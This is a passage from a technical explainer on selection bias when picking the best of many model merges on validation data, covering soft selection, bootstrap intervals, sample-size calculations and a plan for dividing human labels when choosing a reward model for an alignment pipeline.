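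3. It gives each candidate a weight that depends on its score in the scoring half.
4. It averages the candidates' held-out scores using those weights.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4, ten times in the main experiments, and averages the results.

If candidate $j$ scores $S_{rj}$ on the scoring half of split $r$ and $T_{rj}$ on the held-out half, the estimate from $R$ splits is

$$\tilde\theta = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\sum_{j} q_{rj}\,T_{rj}, \qquad q_{rj} = \frac{e^{S_{rj}/\tau}}{\sum_i e^{S_{ri}/\tau}}$$

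This method, called soft selection, gives the average result of deploying one candidate at random, with the weights as probabilities. Hard selection always takes the top scorer, so changing a single item can change which candidate it picks. That makes the usual large-sample theory unreliable near ties. In one simulation, 95% intervals contained the true value as little as 89.8% of the time with hard selection, but 93.7% to 96.0% of the time with soft selection.

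SIREN calculates its interval with a multiplier bootstrap, so the team does not have to rerun the search. For each item $i$, the team works out an influence $\hat\psi_i$, which measures how much the item moves the estimate. An item has a direct effect when it is in the held-out half and an indirect one through the weights when it is in the scoring half. Each bootstrap round draws a standard normal number $\zeta_i$ for every item and shifts the estimate by

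$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\zeta_i\big(\hat\psi_i-\bar\psi\big)$$

where $M$ is the number of items and $\bar\psi$ is the average influence. The spread of these shifts gives the interval.

In a simulation of 50 equally good candidates on 500 items, the top score was 4.29 points too high on average. Its ordinary 95% interval contained the true value only 49.3% of the time, compared with 94.4% for SIREN's interval. The comparison is fair because hard and soft selection have the same true value when all candidates are equal.

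### How much of the SIREN gap is bias

Zhang and colleagues also tested SIREN on real prompt searches. Two search methods looked for better prompts for 11 language models, at four budgets, on the mathematics and law questions of the benchmark MMLU-Pro. The reference value came from 100,000 random splits of the observed scores under the soft-selection rule:

| Setting | Top score minus reference | SIREN minus reference |
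|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 | −0.01 |
| Mathematics, DSPy search | +1.43 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy search | +1.01 | −0.20 |

The top score was therefore 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference on average. Only part of this gap is bias, because the reference is based on a different way of choosing. The experiments used $\tau = 1$ with scores from 0 to 1. A prompt that scores 40% then gets only 1.1 times the weight of one that scores 30%, so the reference is close to the plain average of the shortlist. The best prompt on a shortlist should beat that average even without luck.

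Zhang and colleagues later compared each method with the value of its own selection rule. By this measure, the top score was only 0.22 points too high on average across the 176 combinations, and SIREN was 0.05 points too low. Their mean absolute errors were nearly the same, at 0.22 and 0.24 points. Both were right about whether the search had improved on the default prompt in 165 of the 176 cases.

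This second test probably understates the bias of the top score, because it treats the observed scores as the true ones. It measures how much the choice would vary if someone redrew the items from the same table, and it cannot detect luck in the table itself. The real bias probably lies between the two sets of figures.

A team that will deploy one merge should not read SIREN's default estimate as that merge's accuracy. Setting $\tau = 0.01$ would bring the rule closer to picking a single winner, because a 1-point lead would then multiply a candidate's weight by 2.7, but it would also bring back some of the problems with ties. Since SIREN requires items that the search did not use, a team could often test its winner directly on those items instead.

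### What adaptive search breaks

Apart from sample splitting and SIREN, these methods assume a complete list of candidates that the team could have written down before seeing any scores. If the team leaves 30 failed merges off the list, its simultaneous interval is too narrow. The methods also assume that pairs are drawn independently from the same population. When several pairs share a prompt, the team should resample or split by prompt rather than by pair.

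Resampling the pairs re-ranks the existing merges but does not produce the merges an adaptive search would have built from different pairs. A conditional interval would have to account for every search path that could have led to the same winner.

The corrections can fail badly, as they do for the majority vote of 58 coin-flip predictors. On 400 pairs, the vote scores about 62% and the best single predictor about 56%, but the true accuracy is 50%. The conditional interval would run from about 57% to 67%, because a 6-point lead looks like a clear win. The simultaneous interval for all 59 candidates would run from 54% to 70%, and the hybrid interval would also exclude 50%. By a rough calculation, the m-out-of-N bootstrap with the default exponent would remove about 3 of the 12 points of bias.

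The failure should be milder in a real merge search. Xu and colleagues note that their correction does not cover bias from adaptive submissions. Simultaneous intervals can still work if the team counts every merge the search could have reached. For a single mixing weight with 1,000 possible values, the multiplier is 4.06, and the margin in the example would be 8.1 points.

Sample splitting remains valid after any search, as long as the search did not use the held-out pairs. SIREN's guarantee also holds after an adaptive search if its evaluation items are new, but it covers only the frozen shortlist, not what a second run of the search would produce. Zhang and colleagues leave open-ended adaptive search to future work.

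### Why wrong labels remain

None of these methods corrects the labeller's mistakes, because they all estimate accuracy on new pairs labelled in the same way. As the team added pairs, every valid interval for candidate B from the earlier example would narrow around 76%, even though B would score 72% with human labels.

If the team collects human labels, whether for a direct test or for prediction-powered inference, it should label pairs that were not used to choose the winner. Otherwise it will also have to correct for selection.

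## A selection procedure for an alignment pipeline

Suppose a team needs a reward model for the reinforcement learning stage of its alignment pipeline, and plans to make one by merging a general reward model with a language model specialised in the team's field. It has 60 merge configurations to compare, 2,000 machine-labelled pairs and a budget for 500 human labels. This is a realistic case, since Li and colleagues compared 58 merges for each reward model on only 400 pairs. Before dividing up its labels, the team should ask whether it needs to search over configurations at all.

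### What tuning adds to fixed settings

A team can merge without validation data by using settings that worked elsewhere. Yadav and colleagues found their fixed TIES recipe (the largest 20% of changes and $\lambda = 1$) by tuning merges of small add-on modules for a language model, where $\lambda$ values of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 worked equally well. They then tried the recipe on fully fine-tuned models. For task arithmetic, they used an existing recommendation of $\lambda = 0.4$. The table gives average test scores on two language models (T5) and two image models (ViT):

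| Method | T5-base | T5-large | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 65.9 | 59.6 | 65.8 | 79.6 |
| Task arithmetic, fixed | 73.9 | 73.5 | 60.4 | 83.3 |
| Task arithmetic, tuned | 73.2 | 73.3 | 70.1 | 84.5 |
| TIES, fixed | 69.7 | 74.4 | 72.4 | 86.0 |
| TIES, tuned | 73.9 | 76.9 | 73.6 | 86.0 |

(The paper's summary table prints 73.2 for fixed task arithmetic on T5-base, but its scores for the separate tasks average 73.9.)

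Tuning changed the result by −0.7 to +9.7 points, with a median gain of 1.2. The largest gain came from replacing a bad default. The fixed TIES recipe beat plain averaging by 4 to 15 points without any validation data, so on these models the choice of method usually mattered more than tuning.

The recipe does not work everywhere. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) merged up to 12 public fine-tuned versions of each of four language models and tested the merged models on 16 benchmarks. With TIES, accuracy fell steadily as $\lambda$ rose from 0.1 to 1.9, so they used 0.1 instead of 1. With task arithmetic, accuracy barely changed over the same range. Their software averaged the task vectors, which pointed in largely unrelated directions and mostly cancelled out, so scaling the average made little difference.

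At $\lambda = 1$, this version of task arithmetic is the plain average of the models. It was the only one of the six methods that reliably beat the starting model. With all 12 versions, it scored 1.0 point higher than the starting model on average, compared with 0.1 for TIES. With only two versions, it did no better than the starting model.

Another method, TSV-Merge, combines the main directions of each model's changes. *Model Merging* reports that the method's default scaling of 1.0 was always best on image models, so it needed no tuning. But when Hitit and colleagues merged 12 language models with it, average accuracy fell 2.4 points below the starting model's. A default that works well for one kind of model therefore still needs to be checked on another.

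A long search may add little to a short one. *Modular Expert Merging for Biomedical Retrieval* (Khattab, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of choosing settings for merging specialised search models built on four base models. One tried ten random settings and the other used 50 evaluations by the evolutionary algorithm CMA-ES, and neither was consistently better. On the paper's measure, which scores the top ten search results from 0 to 1, the best merge beat the best single model by 0.018 to 0.025 on each base model. The four merging methods differed by only 0.003 to 0.013.

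Using validation data to weight reward models can make their combination worse. *BaseReward* (2025) combines two reward models by averaging their scores rather than their parameters. When each model was weighted by its accuracy on 1,000 validation pairs, the combination averaged 81.2% on benchmarks with images and 77.6% on text benchmarks. With equal weights, it averaged 82.6% and 80.7%. The validation pairs came from the training datasets, so they may have favoured the model that fitted those datasets best.

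Other results support tuning. In *Large-scale Model Merging via Recovery-aware Task Weighting*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) merged image classifiers for 20 to 100 tasks. They gave more weight to tasks where the merged model failed on validation examples that the task's own model got right. On the larger of two image models, this raised average test accuracy by about 2.2 points with 20 or 50 tasks and 1.0 point with 100, averaged over eleven merging methods. Because a formula set all the task weights and they tuned only one extra number, they had little opportunity to overfit the validation data.

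*The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimated merge weights for simulated users from 100 pairwise choices each. The method starts from equal weights and moves away from them only as far as the choices justify. Across three tasks, the users preferred the resulting models to an equal merge in 64% to 92% of decided comparisons. But these users had deliberately varied tastes, so an equal merge was a weak default for them.

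For the team in the example, tuning will probably gain a point or two. It might also avoid a much worse default, since weighted averaging was the worst method in the search on 400 machine-labelled pairs. Scoring 60 merges takes only hours, so the search is worth running as long as the default remains a candidate until the end. A team with only 100 labels in total should probably skip the search and use the labels to compare a default merge with the unmerged reward model.

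### How many pairs a comparison needs

When two candidates are scored on the same pairs, only the pairs they disagree on distinguish them. Each pair counts as +1 if only the new candidate is right, −1 if only the old one is right, and 0 otherwise. The average is the measured gap, and its standard error is about $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the disagreement rate and $n$ is the number of pairs.

Suppose the team accepts the new candidate only if the measured gap is above $z_1$ standard errors. A candidate whose true gap was exactly at this threshold would pass only half the time. To pass more reliably, its true gap $g$ must be another $z_2$ standard errors higher. Solving for $n$ gives

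$$n \approx \frac{(z_1+z_2)^2\, d}{g^2}$$

$z_1$ is 1.645 for a 5% chance of accepting a candidate that is no better, and $z_2$ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of accepting one that is better by $g$. With 10% disagreement, one comparison needs about 1,550 pairs to detect a 2-point gap and about 6,200 to detect a 1-point gap.

Testing many candidates against the default requires a stricter threshold. With 57 comparisons, the Bonferroni correction allows each a 0.09% chance of error, which raises $z_1$ to 3.13 and the number of pairs required to about 3,900. The 59 comparisons in the example need slightly more. If the machine labels are wrong at random on 20% of pairs, the number rises to about 11,000.

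The team therefore cannot use its 2,000 machine-labelled pairs to prove that the best of 60 merges beats the default by 2 points. It can still use them to eliminate the poor merges and choose a few finalists from the rest.

### Dividing the labels

The plan uses the machine-labelled pairs to narrow the field and the human labels for the final decision:

| Stage | Data | What it achieves | Basis |
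|---|---|---|---|
| Write down the candidates and the rule | None | Keeps the list fixed | Published theory |
| Search | 1,500 machine-labelled pairs | Reduces 60 candidates to two or three | Published theory; the size is a judgement |
| Compare the finalists | 300 human labels on new pairs | Can detect a gap of about 1.8 points | Standard calculation |
| Final test | 200 human labels, used once | Measures accuracy to within 6 points | Published theory; the size is a judgement |
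| Reserve | 500 machine-labelled pairs | Allows one more round of search | Judgement |

The individual steps have support, but none of the studies described so far tested them together.

The main expense is people's time. VL-RewardBench's annotators needed 65 seconds per pair. At that rate, 500 labels take about nine hours and cost $540 at an assumed $60 an hour. Specialists may be slower and charge more. Scoring 60 merges on 1,500 pairs means processing 180,000 responses. If each response is 500 tokens long and one processor handles 10,000 tokens a second, scoring takes two and a half hours, plus the time to build the merges.

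### Choosing the finalists

The team first lists its 60 candidates. Twelve are weighted averages, with mixing weights from 0.2 to 0.75 in steps of 0.05. The other 48 use DARE with either task arithmetic or TIES, each at every combination of six weights and four densities. The default is the equal average, with a weight of 0.5.

If all 60 were equally good and any two disagreed on 10% of pairs, luck would put the top score about 1.3 points above a typical one. The team can reduce this gap by averaging over neighbouring settings. For each DARE method and weight, it averages the scores of the four densities. For weighted averaging, it averages each mixing weight's score with those of its neighbours. If the neighbours' individual errors are independent, luck would put the top average only about 0.6 points above a typical one. Real neighbours share some of these errors, so averaging will help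 less.

The one-standard-error rule picks the simplest candidate whose score is within one standard error of the best, so a small lead isn't enough to select a more complex candidate. Leo Breiman and colleagues popularised the rule in their 1984 book on decision trees. For merges scored on the same 1,500 pairs, the team should use the standard error of the difference between two candidates' scores, which is $\sqrt{0.1/1500}$, or 0.8 points. The team also has to rank the candidates by simplicity beforehand. Here the equal average is the simplest, followed by the other mixing weights and then the DARE merges, which add a density and a random draw.

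Suppose the best DARE group averages 77.9% and the equal average and its neighbours average 77.3%. The gap is less than 0.8 points, so the rule selects the default, which is the equal average. If the best group instead averaged 79%, the default would be too far behind. It is better to average the scores within each group before applying the rule. Applied to 60 separate scores, the rule would often reject an equally good default, because luck alone can produce a lead of more than 0.8 points.

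If the rule picks the default, the team can stop and use all 500 human labels for the final test, which narrows the margin of error to 3.8 points. Otherwise, the team sends three finalists to the next stage: one merge from the best group, one from the best group of another method, and the default. Within a DARE group, it should use a density chosen in advance rather than the top-scoring one, whose score is probably partly due to luck.

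Using two methods guards against failures that the validation pairs cannot show. In the search on 400 machine-labelled pairs, this procedure would have advanced one Tulu-3 merge from each DARE method. The two that Li and colleagues tested scored more than 20 points apart on TextVQA, and human-labelled pairs from that task would probably have exposed a difference that large.

### Spending 500 human labels

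The pairs for human labelling should come from a different source than the validation set, ideally the pipeline itself, with real prompts and responses generated by the policy that the reward model will train. These pairs test whether a finalist learned the labeller's mistakes and whether its performance carries over to the real task.

The team can score 2,000 new unlabelled pairs with all three finalists and have people label only the pairs on which the finalists disagree, because the other pairs cannot separate them. Three finalists can only split two to one, so each split pair counts in exactly two of the three comparisons between finalists. If every two finalists disagree on 10% of pairs, the three will split on 15%, or 300 pairs. Each comparison then has about 200 useful labels, and a finalist that matches at least 113 of them has a statistically significant lead at the 5% level.

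Here is what different divisions of the 500 labels achieve:

| Labels for finalists | Labels for final test | Detectable gap, split pairs only | Detectable gap, random pairs | Final test's margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 100 | 1.5 | 3.9 | 8.5 |
| 300 | 200 | 1.8 | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| 200 | 300 | 2.2 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 400 | 3.0 | 7.9 | 4.2 |

The figures are percentage points for one planned comparison at 75% accuracy. Testing both merges against the default, each at a 2.5% significance level, raises the detectable gap in the second row from 1.8 to 2.0 points. The gain from labelling only split pairs depends on having enough realistic prompts. If the team has only 300 prompts, it must use the random-pairs column. If neither merge clearly beats the default, the team can use the default or try the finalists in best-of-N sampling.

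For the final test, the team labels 200 random pairs that were not used to choose the merge. It cannot reuse the split pairs to measure accuracy, because they are unusually hard. If the chosen merge is right on 150 of the 200 random pairs, its accuracy is 75%, with a 95% interval from 69% to 81%.

The unmerged reward model should be scored on the same pairs. If the two models choose differently on 20% of them, the merge must lead by about 5 points to be clearly better. The machine labeller should also label these pairs, which would give a direct estimate of its error rate on the pipeline's own data.

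### What to record

A reader cannot judge the winner's score without knowing how the team found it. The report on a search should include:

- every candidate scored, including failed merges and the checkpoints considered before merging;
- how many times a person or program saw validation results, and whether these were full scores, category scores or only wins and losses;
- the selection rule and the date the team wrote it down;
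- the labeller's name, version and instructions, and whether any parent model learned from its labels;
- the source and number of pairs at each stage, and what happened to ties;
- the final test score with its interval, and the default's score if the team measured it on the same pairs.

Much of this fits into two sentences: "We compared 60 merges on 1,500 pairs labelled by model X and three finalists on 300 human-labelled pairs. The chosen merge scored 75% (69% to 81%) on 200 further human-labelled pairs, which we used once." The validation score can go in an appendix. A team without a final test should report a corrected interval for the winner instead.

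### Does splitting waste scarce data?

Holding back 500 machine-labelled pairs makes the search slightly worse but leaves the team fresh pairs if it decides to search again. If the merges' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 1 point, searching on 1,500 pairs instead of 2,000 raises the average regret from 0.25 points to 0.31.

The final test is a larger sacrifice, because spending all 500 human labels on the finalists would lower the detectable gap from 1.8 points to 1.4. A team could reasonably skip the test if it only wants the best available merge and will never quote the merge's accuracy or use it to decide whether to replace an existing model. In an alignment pipeline, however, someone will usually need to know the accuracy to decide whether the reward model is good enough to train on.

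### Are human labels good enough?

Annotator errors also make gaps harder to detect. If each annotator departs from the consensus on 11% of pairs, as the earlier calculation suggested, every measured gap shrinks by 22%, and the smallest detectable gap rises from 1.8 points to about 2.3. Split pairs are probably harder than average, so the true figure may be higher.

Taking the majority of three labels per pair would cut the error rate to about 3%, but the team could label only a third as many pairs. One label on each of 300 pairs gives about twice as much information for comparing finalists as three labels on each of 100. Repeated labels make more sense when realistic pairs are scarce. Having a second annotator label 50 pairs would take about an hour and show roughly how often annotators agree.

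Extra labels cannot correct a bias that the annotators share, such as a preference for longer responses, and will only make the team more confident in the wrong finalist. The annotators need written criteria, and the team should check whether the winning finalist simply prefers longer responses.

### When an agent makes thousands of looks

An automated search agent will try more than 60 merges. With 5,000 equally good candidates from a fixed list, luck would raise the top score on 1,500 pairs by about 2.1 points, compared with 1.3 for 60 candidates. That is still manageable, but an agent that builds each merge from earlier results can inflate the top score much more, especially if every layer has its own weight.

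The later stages remain valid no matter how the agent searched, as long as it never had access to the human-labelled pairs. Keeping the default among the finalists also limits the damage from overfitting, because an overfitted merge would have to beat the default on new data. The team should still limit how often the agent gets feedback, and could restrict that feedback with a method such as Thresholdout, the Ladder or REUSE, although 1,500 pairs are few for any of them.

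More agents do not necessarily make better choices. When Brilliantov and colleagues let three parallel agents message one another, the best available solution beat 68.6% of human entrants on average, but the submitted solution beat only 58.9%. The researchers also compared several ways of directing a single search and found no statistically clear winner.

### When to replace the validation set

Rescoring a fixed list of candidates does not by itself make a validation set less reliable. But after one round of redesign, the team should switch to the 500 reserve pairs or collect new ones, unless its search space is very small.

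The reserve can also reveal severe overfitting. Suppose the chosen merge led the default by 5 points on the 1,500 search pairs but by only 1 point on the reserve. That 4-point drop has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A drop of 1 or 2 points would be inconclusive.

Some changes require new validation pairs even if the team has rarely used the old ones. If a parent model was trained on the validation pairs, its merges will score too high on them. If a parent was trained on other preference labels from the same labeller, the team needs a different labeller or human labels. Reinforcement learning also changes how the policy writes, so pairs made from its old responses gradually stop representing the responses the reward model has to judge.

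The final test set needs the strictest rule because if the team sees a disappointing result and returns to the search, those 200 pairs have influenced the next choice and become validation data. A new final test of the same size would take a little under four hours of labelling, a small loss compared with training a policy on the wrong reward model.
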